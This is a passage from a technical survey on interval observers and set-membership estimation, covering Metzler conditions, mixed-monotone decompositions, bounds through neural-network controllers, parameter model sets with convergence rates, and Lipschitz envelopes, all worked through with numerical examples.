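The commands and readings cancel out of the width formula, so the designer can calculate the widths before the system runs, but a favourable reading cannot narrow the interval. For the robot on a line with θ = 1, A and C are both 1, and the formula becomes e(t+1) = |1 − L|e(t) + 0.2 + 0.4|L|. With L = 1, the predicted interval is 0.6 wide at every step after the first, which is the smallest steady width any gain can give. An intersecting filter had narrowed the robot's position to an interval 0.3 wide after a favourable reading, and its next prediction would be only 0.5 wide.

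In return, the observer needs very little computation. Each entry of M appears in only one of M's two parts, so the products with M take n² multiplications per bound. With 30 state variables, that is 1,800 multiplications for both bounds.

### Correct order and bounded width

With L = 0, the robot's observer does not use its sensor readings, and the interval always contains the robot but widens by 0.2 at every step. Bako and Andrieu (2018), in *On the tightest interval-valued state estimator for linear systems*, therefore define an interval estimator by two requirements. The true state must stay between the bounds, and the bounds must stay finite as long as the disturbances, sensor errors and readings do.

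Splitting M into its positive and negative parts keeps the lower bound below the upper bound. The width between them stays bounded if the spectral radius of |M|, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which repeated multiplication by a matrix eventually stretches or shrinks a typical vector at each step.

Take a system with two state variables, no control input and

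A = [[0.5, −0.2], [0.1, 0.6]],

where each inner bracket is a row. The disturbance on each variable is at most 0.1, and L = 0, so the observer uses no readings. Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1. A careless designer might compute the next upper bounds by putting the current upper bounds into the model. For the first variable this gives 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, including the disturbance. But the true state could be (1, −1), which leads to 0.7 even without a disturbance. The split uses the second variable's lower bound instead and gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

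The matrix of absolute values, |A| = [[0.5, 0.2], [0.1, 0.6]], has a spectral radius of 0.7. Both widths therefore shrink from 2 to 1.6, 1.32 and 1.12 in the first three steps. They converge to about 0.67, the solution of e = 0.7e + 0.2.

The smallest intervals that contain every reachable state settle at widths of about 0.56 and 0.55, so the observer's are about a fifth wider than necessary. The excess again comes from the wrapping effect. Over two steps, the first variable's effect on itself is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23, but the observer adds the absolute values of the two terms and gets 0.27. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that a linear system with no negative entries in its matrix has no such excess.

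If M has negative entries, the spectral radius of |M| can exceed 1 even though the system is stable, and the bounds then grow without limit, as they did for Revol's filter.

Bako and Andrieu derive the tightest possible interval estimator for continuous-time linear systems. Its width depends on how each past disturbance affects the present state, and in general a finite list of numbers cannot summarize that history. In practice a designer has to approximate the estimator, accepting wider intervals to reduce computation.

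### The Metzler condition

Many physical models are in continuous time. In the simplest design for these models, each bound is computed from its own copy of the model, independently of the other bound. The gap g between the upper bound and the true state then obeys dg/dt = (A − LC)g plus nonnegative terms.

The upper bound can fail only if some component of g passes through zero. When that component is zero, its own diagonal entry has no effect, so only a negative off-diagonal entry can push it down. A matrix with no negative off-diagonal entries is a Metzler matrix, and control theorists call the corresponding system cooperative.

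Raïssi presents the resulting theorem, which he credits to Gouzé and colleagues. If A − LC is Metzler, the bounds stay on the correct sides of the state. If it is also Hurwitz (all its eigenvalues have negative real parts), the interval's width stays bounded. In discrete time, the corresponding conditions for this simple design are that A − LC has no negative entries, even on the diagonal, and has a spectral radius below 1.

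Sometimes no gain meets both conditions. Raïssi's example amounts to a cart that moves without friction. Its position p changes at its speed s, the command sets its acceleration, and the sensor measures only p. With gains l₁ and l₂,

A − LC = [[−l₁, 1], [−l₂, 0]].

The Metzler condition requires l₂ ≤ 0 and the Hurwitz condition requires l₂ > 0, so no gain can satisfy both. To estimate the speed from position readings, the observer has to lower its speed estimate whenever its position estimate is above the reading. But an upper bound on position is meant to stay above the true position, so the correction would keep lowering the upper bound on speed, possibly below the true speed. Splitting the matrix keeps the bounds correct here, but then no gain keeps the width finite.

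### Changing coordinates and choosing the gain

The usual remedy is to describe the state with different variables. For the cart, let z₁ = p − s and z₂ = 2p − s. If u is the commanded acceleration and w its disturbance, then

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + p − u − w

dz₂/dt = −2z₂ + 4p − u − w

Each new variable decays and neither affects the other, so both conditions hold. The observer replaces p with the sensor reading and allows for the sensor's error. If the disturbance is at most 0.1 and the sensor error at most 0.2, the widths settle at 0.6 for z₁ and 0.9 for z₂. Since p = z₂ − z₁ and s = z₂ − 2z₁, the widths for position and speed are 1.5 and 2.1.

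These widths are finite but poor, because the sensor alone bounds the position to a width of 0.4. The choice of variables corresponds to the gains l₁ = 3 and l₂ = 2. With l₁ = 20.5 and l₂ = 10, the new variables are 0.5p − s and 20p − s, and the widths fall to 0.44 for position and 0.82 for speed.

Raïssi describes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, for finding a gain that satisfies both conditions and limits how much the disturbances widen the interval. If no gain satisfies both conditions, as for the cart in its original variables, the program has no solution and the designer has to change coordinates first.

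If A − LC has complex eigenvalues, the state rotates as it decays. According to Raïssi, an interval observer can then be built using coordinates that change with time, for any gain L that makes A − LC Hurwitz. For systems in which each pair of variables rotates separately, Xie and Alanwar study enclosing each pair in a disk, which stays a disk when it rotates. They prove that, for a single uncertain input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the smallest radius that contains the reachable states.

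These remedies are easiest to apply when the designer knows the matrices exactly. Rauh, Jaulin and Lahme, in *Assessment of the Accuracy of Interval Observers by a Zonotopic Approach* (2025), point out that a Metzler matrix is extremely hard to obtain when A and C are uncertain or come from a nonlinear model rewritten in linear form. They propose to measure how much accuracy is lost by imposing the Metzler condition by running the same observer with zonotopes, once with a gain that satisfies the condition and once with a gain chosen freely. They also suggest running several estimators side by side and using each to tighten the others' bounds. This is sound because the true state lies in all of their sets, but it requires computing intersections, which interval observers otherwise avoid.

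### Nonlinear systems

In a linear model, the sign of each entry of M determines which bound to use. In a nonlinear model, increasing one variable can push another up in some regions and down in others. *Interval Observers for non monotone systems* (2005), an early paper on biological processes, handles this by writing the nonlinear part as the sum of an increasing and a decreasing function.

Mixed-monotone decomposition generalizes the step. For a system x(t+1) = f(x(t)), a decomposition function F takes two arguments and has three properties:

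- F(x, x) = f(x)
- F never decreases when its first argument increases
- F never increases when its second argument increases

The observer updates its bounds by hi(t+1) = F(hi(t), lo(t)) and lo(t+1) = F(lo(t), hi(t)). If x lies between lo and hi, then f(x) = F(x, x) ≤ F(hi, x) ≤ F(hi, lo), so f(x) is at most the new upper bound. The proof for the lower bound is similar.

The function f(x) = 2x − 2x², with x between 0 and 1, is a simple model of a population that grows when small and shrinks when crowded. Its first term increases with x and its second decreases, so F(a, b) = 2a − 2b² is a decomposition function. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the upper bound is F(0.6, 0.4) = 1.2 − 0.32 = 0.88 and the lower bound is F(0.4, 0.6) = 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. These bounds are correct but too wide to be of much use, since the true range is only 0.48 to 0.50.

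A better choice of F gives much tighter bounds. Khajenejad and colleagues build theirs from limits on the slope of f. They subtract a straight line steep enough that the remainder only rises or only falls, then bound the line and the remainder separately. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the slope of f lies between −2 and 2, and subtracting 2x gives the poor decomposition above. But between 0.4 and 0.6, the slope lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so subtracting 0.4x is enough. This gives F(a, b) = 0.4a + f(b) − 0.4b and bounds of 0.40 and 0.56, an interval 0.16 wide instead of 0.80.

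Khajenejad and colleagues apply the same construction to the sensor equation and add a gain as in the linear case. The bounds are again in the correct order for any gain. They also give computer-checkable conditions for gains that make the width shrink to zero. Their model has no disturbances or sensor errors. *H∞-optimal Interval Observer Synthesis for Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamical Systems via Mixed-Monotone Decompositions* (2022) adds both to the equations for the bounds.

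### Neural networks in the loop

Many controlled systems now contain a neural network, often as the controller. The sign-splitting method extends to the network if the observer's designer knows its weights. In *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, Xiang (2021) builds two auxiliary networks from the original to compute a lower and an upper bound on its output. To find a layer's upper bound, the method multiplies positive weights by the inputs' upper bounds and negative weights by their lower bounds, adds the layer's constants, and applies the activation function. The usual activation functions never decrease, so they preserve the order of the bounds.

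Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 0.5, the neuron's output is at most 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. The lowest possible result is 0 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, which is replaced with zero, so the output is at least 0. Repeating this calculation layer by layer bounds the output of the whole network.

The rule doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose two hidden neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The network always outputs 0, but the computed bounds are −1 and 1.

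Xiang developed the method because exact verification is too slow to use while a system is running. Some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network had taken more than 100 hours to verify. The observer needs only the two auxiliary networks and a few matrix products. A linear program finds its gains, subject to the Metzler condition and a condition that keeps the width bounded. The width condition includes an upper limit on how much the network can amplify the gap between the bounds. This limit is the product of the weight sizes across all layers, so for a deep network it can be too large for any gain to satisfy the condition.

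This difficulty disappears if the network receives only sensor readings and the sensors are exact. Both auxiliary networks then get the same readings as the real one, and the choice of gains no longer depends on the network or its size. Xiang makes both assumptions. If the sensors had errors, the designer would have to bound the network's response to a range of readings.

Xiang tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a network controls a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The sensors measure the controlled car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The observer assumes only that the front car's acceleration command lies between −3 and 2 metres per second squared. All six variables stayed within the observer's bounds throughout the simulation.

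However, the example cannot meet the method's condition for bounded width. If both cars were ten metres further along the road, every reading would be the same, so no gain can reduce the uncertainty about their absolute positions. This matters little for avoiding a collision, since the sensors measure the distance between the cars directly. But the sensors also provide both speeds, so the accelerations are the only safety-relevant quantities the observer has to estimate.

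Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, keep the auxiliary networks but choose the gains differently. They use the fact that a line through any two points on the curve of a common activation function, tanh, has a slope between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δv and its output by Δψ, then

Δψ(Δv − Δψ) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. Replacing each neuron's activation function with one such inequality in the stability proof makes the search for gains a convex optimisation problem, for which reliable solvers exist.

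In one simulation, a car drove at 30 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 400 metres, while a network with two hidden layers of five neurons steered it back towards the centre of the lane. The state consisted of the car's distance from the centre, its heading error and the rates at which both changed. All four variables stayed within their bounds for the ten seconds of the simulation. But the example has four exact sensors whose readings determine all four variables, so a monitor could calculate the state directly without an observer.

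Both simulations confirm that the bounds are correct, which the proofs already guarantee. The simulations provide little evidence on whether the bounds would be tight enough to be useful with noisy or missing sensors, and neither compares the width of its bounds with that of another estimator's.

Some networks also update an internal state at each step, and the signs in that update matter as they do in a physical model. Xie and Alanwar show that in Mamba, a network design for long sequences, each internal variable depends on its own previous value through a factor that is never negative. Given bounds on the factors and inputs at each step, repeating the update therefore adds no further looseness to the interval bounds on the state. They also construct a small LSTM, an older type of network, for which the bounds settle at a width of at least 0.94 however small the input uncertainty, even though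 the network's true state varies only in proportion to that uncertainty.

These designs all require a known network. An observer can learn an unknown part of the model as it runs. In the simulations in *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026), this made the intervals more than ten times narrower.

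## Bounding the parameters of a learned model

An agent that has to learn its model can also apply set-membership estimation to the model's parameters. Each observed transition rules out the parameter values that could explain it only with a disturbance larger than the assumed bound. This assumes for now that the agent measures its state exactly and that the parameters stay constant.

### The model set

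A linear model with unknown parameters has the form

x(t+1) = θz(t) + w(t)

The vector z(t) lists the n_x state variables and the n_u components of the action, and θ is a matrix of n_x(n_x + n_u) unknown numbers. If a candidate θ̂ were the true matrix, the disturbance at step t would have been x(t+1) − θ̂z(t). The agent can calculate this number, called the residual, because it has observed both x(t+1) and z(t). If the residual lies outside the set W of admissible disturbances, the agent discards θ̂. After T transitions, it is left with the model set:

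Θ(T) = { θ̂ : x(t+1) − θ̂z(t) in W for t = 0, …, T − 1 }

The true θ is always in this set, because its residuals are the actual disturbances. The parameters are constant, so there is no prediction step and the set never grows.

If each component of the disturbance is at most w_max in size, a candidate survives a transition when every row i satisfies

x_i(t+1) − w_max ≤ θ̂_i z(t) ≤ x_i(t+1) + w_max

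The observations x_i(t+1) and z(t) are known numbers here, so these inequalities are linear in the unknown θ̂. Each transition adds 2n_x inequalities. A linear program can find the lowest and highest values of each parameter that are consistent with the data.

The robot on a line has one unknown parameter, the distance θ it travels per unit of command, and disturbance shifts each move by at most 0.1 in either direction. A command of 1 moves it 0.95, so θ lies in [0.85, 1.05]. A command of 2 then moves it 1.70, so 2θ lies in [1.60, 1.80] and θ in [0.80, 0.90]. Together, the two moves limit θ to [0.85, 0.90].

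The larger command gives the narrower interval because it doubles the effect of θ but not the disturbance. In general, a command u leaves an interval of width 0.2/|u|, and a command of zero gives no information about θ. Lowering the upper limit on θ immediately permits larger commands. From a position of exactly 2.0, an agent that must allow for θ as high as 1.2 can command at most 0.75. With an upper limit of 0.90, it can command 1.0.

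### Persistent excitation

More data does not help if all the data are alike. Take a system with one state variable,

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t),

whose controller always sets u = −0.5x. The data then depend only on a − 0.5b. If the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 1, the pair a = 1.4 and b = 2 fits equally well, and so does a = −0.1 and b = −1. However long the agent watches, it can't tell whether its own action pushes the state up or down. The model set is an infinitely long strip.

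Persistent excitation excludes such cases. It holds if there are numbers α > 0 and m such that, in every window of m successive steps and for every vector v of length 1, the average of (v · z(t))² is at least α². So no direction can stay perpendicular to z(t) for a whole window. The controller above does not meet this condition because 0.5x + u is always zero.

The usual remedy is to add a small random variation to each command. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic version of the condition, which such variations can satisfy. At every step, whatever happened before, z(t) must have at least a fixed chance of having a sizeable component in any given direction. This implies persistent excitation with high probability.

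Excitation can also be present but weak. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception*, Tang, Lasserre and Yang (2023) simulated a chain in which a third variable drives a second with strength θ₂, and the second drives the first with strength θ₁. Disturbances of at most 0.1 act on only the first and third variables. With θ₂ = 0.00001, the second variable never exceeds about a millionth, so its effect on the first is hard to distinguish from the disturbances and θ₁ is very hard to learn. The balls they computed around the model set were much larger than with θ₂ = 1, as they should be, because the agent does not know θ₁.

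### Why the set shrinks

Excitation alone isn't enough to shrink the set to a point. If θ is the true parameter, a candidate θ̂ = θ + γ has residual w(t) − γz(t). The agent discards the candidate only when this residual falls outside W, which requires the actual disturbance w(t) to be close enough to the boundary of W that subtracting γz(t) takes it outside.

Suppose the robot repeats a command of 1 and a candidate is too high by 0.05. The candidate's residual is w − 0.05, so the agent discards it only after a disturbance below −0.05. If disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, this happens in a quarter of all moves, and the candidate has a 0.3% chance of remaining after 20 moves. If the floor is smooth enough that disturbances never exceed 0.02 in magnitude, the agent never discards it.

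In this example, the width of the whole interval after T moves has a simple formula:

width = 0.2 − (largest w so far − smallest w so far)

On the smooth floor, the interval never becomes narrower than 0.16, because the assumed limit is looser than necessary. With evenly spread disturbances, the average width is 0.4/(T + 1), or 0.036 after ten moves and 0.004 after a hundred. The agent therefore learns more from rough conditions than from smooth ones, provided the disturbances stay within the assumed limit.

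Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet (2019) prove a general version in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control*. Let p(ε) be a lower bound on the chance that a disturbance falls within ε of any given point on the boundary of W. If the data are exciting with strength β over every N steps, then in each window of N steps the agent has a probability of at least p(ε√(β/N)) of discarding any given candidate whose error is at least ε. The candidate's chance of survival therefore shrinks geometrically with each window, and the model set converges to the true θ with probability 1. Li and colleagues credit this as the first convergence proof for linear dynamical systems. Earlier proofs treated regression problems in which z(t) was fixed in advance, whereas a system's state depends on its past disturbances.

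Lu and colleagues also allow for states estimated from noisy measurements. Sensor errors slow learning considerably. If the robot's sensor errs by up to 0.2, the distance between two readings can be off by up to 0.4, and the disturbance adds up to 0.1 more. After a single command of 1, the interval for θ is then 1.0 wide instead of 0.2.

### The rate of convergence

Li and colleagues were the first to show how fast the model set of a linear dynamical system shrinks. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

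- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, which varies in every direction, and no component exceeds w_max.
- The vector z(t) stays bounded and satisfies the probabilistic excitation condition.
- The limit is tight. For every ε > 0, each component of the disturbance comes within ε of w_max, and within ε of −w_max, with probability at least some q(ε) > 0.

Only the convergence rate needs the randomness. The model set contains the true θ without it.

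The theorem bounds the probability that the set's diameter, the largest distance between two of its members, exceeds a given δ. For any block length m smaller than T, this probability is at most

(T/m) · C₁ · exp(−a₃m) + C₂ · (1 − q(cδ/√n_x))^(T/m)

The constants a₃ and c depend on how strongly the data excite the system, and C₁ and C₂ also depend on the number of variables. If q(ε) is at least proportional to ε, as it is for uniform disturbances, then with high probability the diameter is at most of order

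n_x^1.5 · (n_x + n_u)² / T,

apart from logarithmic factors.

The proof divides the T steps into blocks of m. The first term bounds the chance that some block fails to excite the system in every direction. The second bounds the chance that a candidate with a large error survives. There are infinitely many such candidates, so the proof covers all possible directions of error with a finite grid and treats each grid direction separately. In a well-excited block, an error in that direction noticeably changes the prediction for at least one step. With probability at least q(cδ/√n_x), the disturbance at that step is close enough to its limit to eliminate the error. The error must avoid elimination in all T/m blocks to survive, which gives the power in the formula.

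Independence is the delicate part, because knowing that a whole block was exciting gives information about the disturbances in it, which helped to move the state. Li and colleagues therefore pick the first step in the block at which the error matters. The agent can recognise this step from z(t) alone, before the disturbance arrives, so the disturbance is still an independent draw.

The dimension factor comes from the same argument. The number of grid directions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the logarithm of that number contributes a factor of n_x(n_x + n_u). The blocks must be long enough to excite all of z, which contributes another factor of n_x + n_u. The final factor of √n_x arises because an error can be spread over all the state variables, leaving little in any one of them. Doubling the numbers of states and actions multiplies the bound by about 11. Li and colleagues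 suspect that their proof overestimates this growth, because the sets in their simulations grew much more slowly with dimension.

*System Identification Under Bounded Noise* (2025) proves that, with bounded independent disturbances, no estimator's worst-case error can fall faster than 1/T. For Gaussian disturbances, which are unbounded, the best possible rate is the slower 1/√T. The rates differ because, when disturbances are bounded, a single transition can permanently rule out a candidate.

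How much data this takes depends on how often disturbances come close to the limit. Disturbances that follow a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations land in a thin margin next to the limit about 38 times less often than uniform disturbances do. The set still shrinks in proportion to 1/T in the long run, but the agent needs about 38 times as many transitions to reach the same width. If the bell curve is not cut off, disturbances will eventually exceed any fixed limit, and the agent might discard the true parameters. For that case, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set that contains the true parameters with high probability.

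### Disturbances of other shapes

Li and colleagues assume the same limit for every component of the disturbance, but in real systems the limits are rarely equal. In a power grid, for example, wind and solar output fluctuates more at some sites than at others. Using the largest limit for every site would be sound, but it would be loose at sites with smaller fluctuations, and the model set might never shrink to a point.

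*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the theorem to any bounded convex set W with a non-empty interior. It first uses the same condition as Lu and colleagues, that disturbances come close to every point on the boundary, but this gives a poor rate. For uniform disturbances in a box, the probability of landing within ε of a given corner is proportional to ε^(n_x), so the bound falls only as T^(−1/n_x). With four state variables, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

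Xu and Li then show that disturbances only need to reach a thin slice of W along each of several flat boundaries that together enclose W, rather than every corner. If the disturbances are uniform on a polytope, the probability of landing in the slice along a face is proportional to the slice's thickness ε, which restores the 1/T rate. The bound also depends on a constant ξ between 0 and 1, which measures how well the chosen boundaries cover all directions and equals 1/√n_x for a box.

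A ball has no flat faces, so a slice of thickness ε off its edge is much smaller than one off a polytope's face. The proved rate is T^(−2/(n_x+1)), which is 1/√T for three state variables and slower for more. The slower rate may again be due more to the proof than to the method. On a simulated model of a Boeing 747, Xu and Li found only slightly worse performance with a ball than with a polytope.

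They also tested what happens when the agent replaces a disk of disturbances with a polygon drawn around it. The model set shrank as the polygon went from a square to an octagon to 16 sides, and it was smallest for the disk itself. Every side of each polygon touches the disk, so disturbances can still approach every limit the agent assumes, which they could not do if the enclosure left a gap on some side.

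### Nonlinear models

The inequalities stay linear in the parameters if z(t) contains nonlinear functions of the state and action. The model becomes

x(t+1) = θφ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where φ is a list of functions, called features, that the agent knows in advance. A pendulum's model, for instance, includes the sine of its angle, multiplied by an unknown number that depends on the pendulum's length. A neural network also fits this form if the agent adjusts only the weights of its last layer.

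*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that random commands excite every feature if the features are real-analytic, which means that each one equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, sines, exponentials and GELU, a common activation function in neural networks, are all real-analytic. The theorem also assumes that the system is stable, that disturbances and random commands are bounded, and that neither takes values only in a set of zero volume, which rules out a disturbance that is always exactly 1 or −1. If disturbances approach their limits often enough, the model set again shrinks at a rate of 1/T.

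A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. No feature is a weighted sum of the others, so a weighted sum of features whose weights are not all zero cannot be zero everywhere. Random commands and disturbances therefore make the sum nonzero with positive probability. Because the state and command stay in a bounded region, one positive lower bound on this probability holds for all such weightings and all starting points, which gives the excitation condition.

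Smoothness alone is not enough. Musavi and colleagues construct the system

x(t+1) = a·f(x(t) − 4) + bu(t) + w(t),

where f(s) is exp(−1/s²) for positive s and zero otherwise. This function has derivatives of every order but is not analytic at zero. The true a and b are both 1, commands range from −2 to 2, and disturbances from −1 to 1. Starting from zero, the state never exceeds 3, so f(x − 4) is always zero. The agent learns b as precisely as it likes and never learns anything about a. If the agent later uses larger commands that take it past 4, its model set will still allow every initially possible value of a, so the set gives no false assurance about the unexplored region.

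The theorem is more useful for showing that the set converges than for estimating how much data an agent needs. Musavi and colleagues prove that the constants describing excitation are positive, but they give no general formula for them, and the constants may become very small as the number of features grows.

### Keeping the computation manageable

The number of inequalities grows with every transition. This doesn't matter for a single parameter, because the robot only has to store the two ends of its interval, but with several parameters the exact set can become arbitrarily complicated.

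However, many of the inequalities are redundant. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,000 steps of a pendulum with three unknown parameters and a limit on the total length of the disturbance vector, which gives one quadratic constraint per step. A constraint is redundant if every model that satisfies all the others also satisfies it. Checking this exactly is too hard, so their algorithm uses a conservative test that may keep a redundant constraint but never removes a necessary one. It kept 19 constraints, which describe exactly the same set of models as the original 1,000.

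If pruning is not enough, the agent can enclose the model set in a simpler shape. An ellipsoid is convenient because its centre also serves as a best guess with a known worst-case error. Finding the smallest enclosing ellipsoid is intractable in general, so Tang and colleagues compute a sequence of enclosures that get closer to the smallest one as the computation grows. On the pendulum, pruning let them go much further along this sequence and obtain far smaller enclosures. They say their method is still limited to small and medium-sized problems.

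An agent can also discard data, because the larger set still contains the true parameters. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019) uses a moving window of recent data and a parameter set of fixed complexity, which caps the computation per step but adds some conservatism.

Lu and colleagues fix the directions of the set's faces in advance. At each step, they solve a linear program for each face to move it inwards as far as the previous set and the latest few transitions allow. Using several transitions together is important because they can shrink the set even when none of them would alone. Suppose the set is a box in which a and b both range from 0 to 1. One transition shows that a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another that a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Neither alone moves any side of the box, but together they confine both a and b to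 between 0.3 and 0.7. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) accordingly proves convergence if each update uses a window of transitions at least as long as the one over which the data are exciting.

The guarantee for fixed faces is much weaker than for the exact set. In the proof by Lu and colleagues, all N disturbances in a window have to come near suitable limits, where the exact set needs only one. If each does so with probability 1/4 and N is 6, the chance per window is 1 in 4,096. The practical loss can be far smaller. Musavi and colleagues compared the exact set with a fixed-face version on a simulated pendulum, and measured how long each took to determine the parameters to within 0.0001:

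| Model set | Transitions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | about 3,500 | 187 s |
| Fixed faces | about 4,500 | 17 s |

The fixed-face version needed about 30% more data but an eleventh of the time. This pendulum has only two unknown parameters, though, and a few fixed faces fit a two-dimensional set much more easily than one with dozens of dimensions.

Zonotopes offer another enclosure, which is useful for predicting future states because the algorithm can multiply a zonotope of models by a zonotope of states. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) builds such a set directly from the data. Collect the observed next states in a matrix X, the vectors z(t) in a matrix Z and the unknown disturbances in a matrix D, so that X = θZ + D. If the data are varied enough, there is a matrix R with ZR = I, and therefore

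θ = (X − D)R

Letting D range over all admissible disturbances gives a zonotope of matrices that contains the true θ.

For the robot's two moves, X is (0.95, 1.70) and Z is (1, 2). The standard choice of R, the pseudoinverse, has entries 0.2 and 0.4. It gives a centre of 0.87 and a margin of 0.06, so θ lies in [0.81, 0.93], more than twice as wide as the exact interval, [0.85, 0.90]. Another valid R, with entries 0 and 0.5, uses only the second move and gives [0.80, 0.90]. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) proposes an R other than the pseudoinverse and selects the inputs used to collect the data.

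The zonotope is loose because it allows every combination of disturbances, including combinations that contradict the data, so more data may not make it tighter. If the robot repeats a command of 1, the zonotope is at least 0.2 wide for every choice of R, however many moves the robot makes, while the exact interval shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

A constrained version removes the contradictory combinations by requiring that a single θ explain all the transitions. In the example, 0.95 − w₁ must be half of 1.70 − w₂. Together with the limits on w₁ and w₂, this restricts w₁ to between 0.05 and 0.10, which gives the exact interval for θ, [0.85, 0.90]. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* notes that the tighter sets take more computation, as constrained zonotopes do in state estimation.

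## Bounding unknown functions and neural world models

Model sets suit an agent that knows which features make up the dynamics but not their coefficients. Often the agent doesn't know the features either. For example, nobody can write down a formula, even one with unknown coefficients, for how another driver will react to being overtaken. Data alone can bound such a function only at the points the agent has already tried, because the function could take any value between them. Bounding it elsewhere requires a further assumption, commonly a limit on how fast the function can change.

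### Envelopes from a Lipschitz constant

A function h has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs a and b,

|h(a) − h(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖,

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the inputs. Suppose the agent has tried inputs z₁, …, z_N and knows that each h(zᵢ) lies between loᵢ and hiᵢ. At any other input z, h can exceed hiᵢ by at most L times the distance from zᵢ. This holds for every data point, so the agent can use whichever gives the lowest limit. The same reasoning gives a limit from below:

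upper(z) = the smallest of hiᵢ + L‖z − zᵢ‖ over all i

lower(z) = the largest of loᵢ − L‖z − zᵢ‖ over all i

These two functions are the envelopes of h. For example, suppose L is 2, h(0) is between 0.9 and 1.1, and h(1) is between 1.4 and 1.6. The input 0.5 is half a unit from both points, so h(0.5) can differ from h(0) and from h(1) by at most 1. The first point limits h(0.5) to [−0.1, 2.1] and the second limits it to [0.4, 2.6], so it lies in [0.4, 2.1].

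That interval is 1.7 wide, although the agent knows h at both neighbouring points to within 0.2. It is as narrow as the data and the Lipschitz constant allow, because each envelope has Lipschitz constant 2 and fits the data, so either could be the true function. Only more data or a smaller constant can narrow the interval.

A smaller constant gives narrower intervals, but a finite data set can't prove that a constant is large enough, because h might be steeper between two of the points. The data can only rule out constants that are too small. In the example, h rises by at least 0.3 between 0 and 1, which rules out constants below 0.3. The smallest constant that fits the data, 0.3, would make the envelopes meet at 0.5 and pin h(0.5) to 1.25. Showing that a constant is large enough takes outside knowledge, such as the largest force a motor can exert.

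If the agent also knows each input it tried only to within a distance r, it has to move both envelopes outwards by Lr. With r = 0.05, the interval for h(0.5) becomes [0.3, 2.2]. Khajenejad, Jin and Yong (2020), in *Interval Observers for Simultaneous State and Model Estimation*, credit earlier researchers with envelopes for exact data and build on their own extension to inexact data. An agent that estimates its state needs this extension because its inputs are intervals.

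Envelopes allow h to have any shape, but the list of its inputs must still be complete. The coasting robot's next position also depends on the length of its last step, so no function of position and command alone can predict it, whatever the function's Lipschitz constant.

### How the need for data grows

Each observed transition restricts the parameters of a linear model, and therefore its predictions everywhere. If the agent has only a Lipschitz constant for h, a transition restricts h mainly near where it was observed, so the agent has to collect transitions throughout the region where it wants useful bounds.

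Suppose every input ranges from 0 to 1 and the agent takes data on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. With n inputs, the grid has 10ⁿ cells, and halving the spacing multiplies that number by 2ⁿ. For a car model with six state variables, the grid has a million cells. At one reading every 10 milliseconds, visiting them all would take nearly three hours, even if the car never repeated a cell. For 30 water tanks, the grid has 10³⁰ cells, while a linear model of the same tanks has 900 parameters.

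Even if the agent knows h exactly at every point of a full grid, the bounds can still be 0.2 wide halfway between two neighbouring points when L is 2. With n inputs, the centre of a grid cell is √n times as far from the nearest grid point, so the width there can reach 0.2√n.

An agent doesn't need data from every cell, though. A delivery robot that follows the same few corridors needs tight bounds only near those corridors, and a modest data set can supply them. The envelopes are rightly wide everywhere else, so the robot may be unable to certify any action when it has to leave its usual route.

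### Estimating the state and the unknown function together

In many systems, physics supplies most of the model and only one part is unknown. Khajenejad, Jin and Yong study this case. In simplified form, their model is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), q(t), u(t)) + w(t)

q(t+1) = h(x(t), q(t), u(t))

The agent knows f and the sensor function g. The unknown input q could be another driver's acceleration, and h is the unknown rule for how q changes. The agent has a Lipschitz constant for h and bounds on the disturbances and sensor errors.

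The difficulty is circular. The agent needs the values of x and q to learn h, but it knows them only as intervals, and it needs h to keep those intervals narrow. The observer therefore alternates between the two tasks:

1. Prediction: it computes the next interval for x with mixed-monotone bounds on f, and the next interval for q with the current envelopes of h.
2. Correction: it removes the parts of these intervals that do not fit the new sensor reading. To do so, it encloses g between linear functions over the current box. These fit more closely on a smaller box, so it repeats the step until the intervals stop shrinking.
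3. Learning: it stores the corrected intervals as a new data point for h and recomputes the envelopes.

Suppose the function h from the worked example depends only on q, and q is now 0.5. The envelopes then bound the next value of q to [0.4, 2.1]. If a sensor reading narrows this to [1.2, 1.6], the agent has learned that h(0.5) lies in [1.2, 1.6]. The bounds at nearby inputs also shrink, with those on h(0.6) going from [0.6, 2.3] to [1.0, 1.8], so the next prediction near that point will be tighter, and so will the data it produces.

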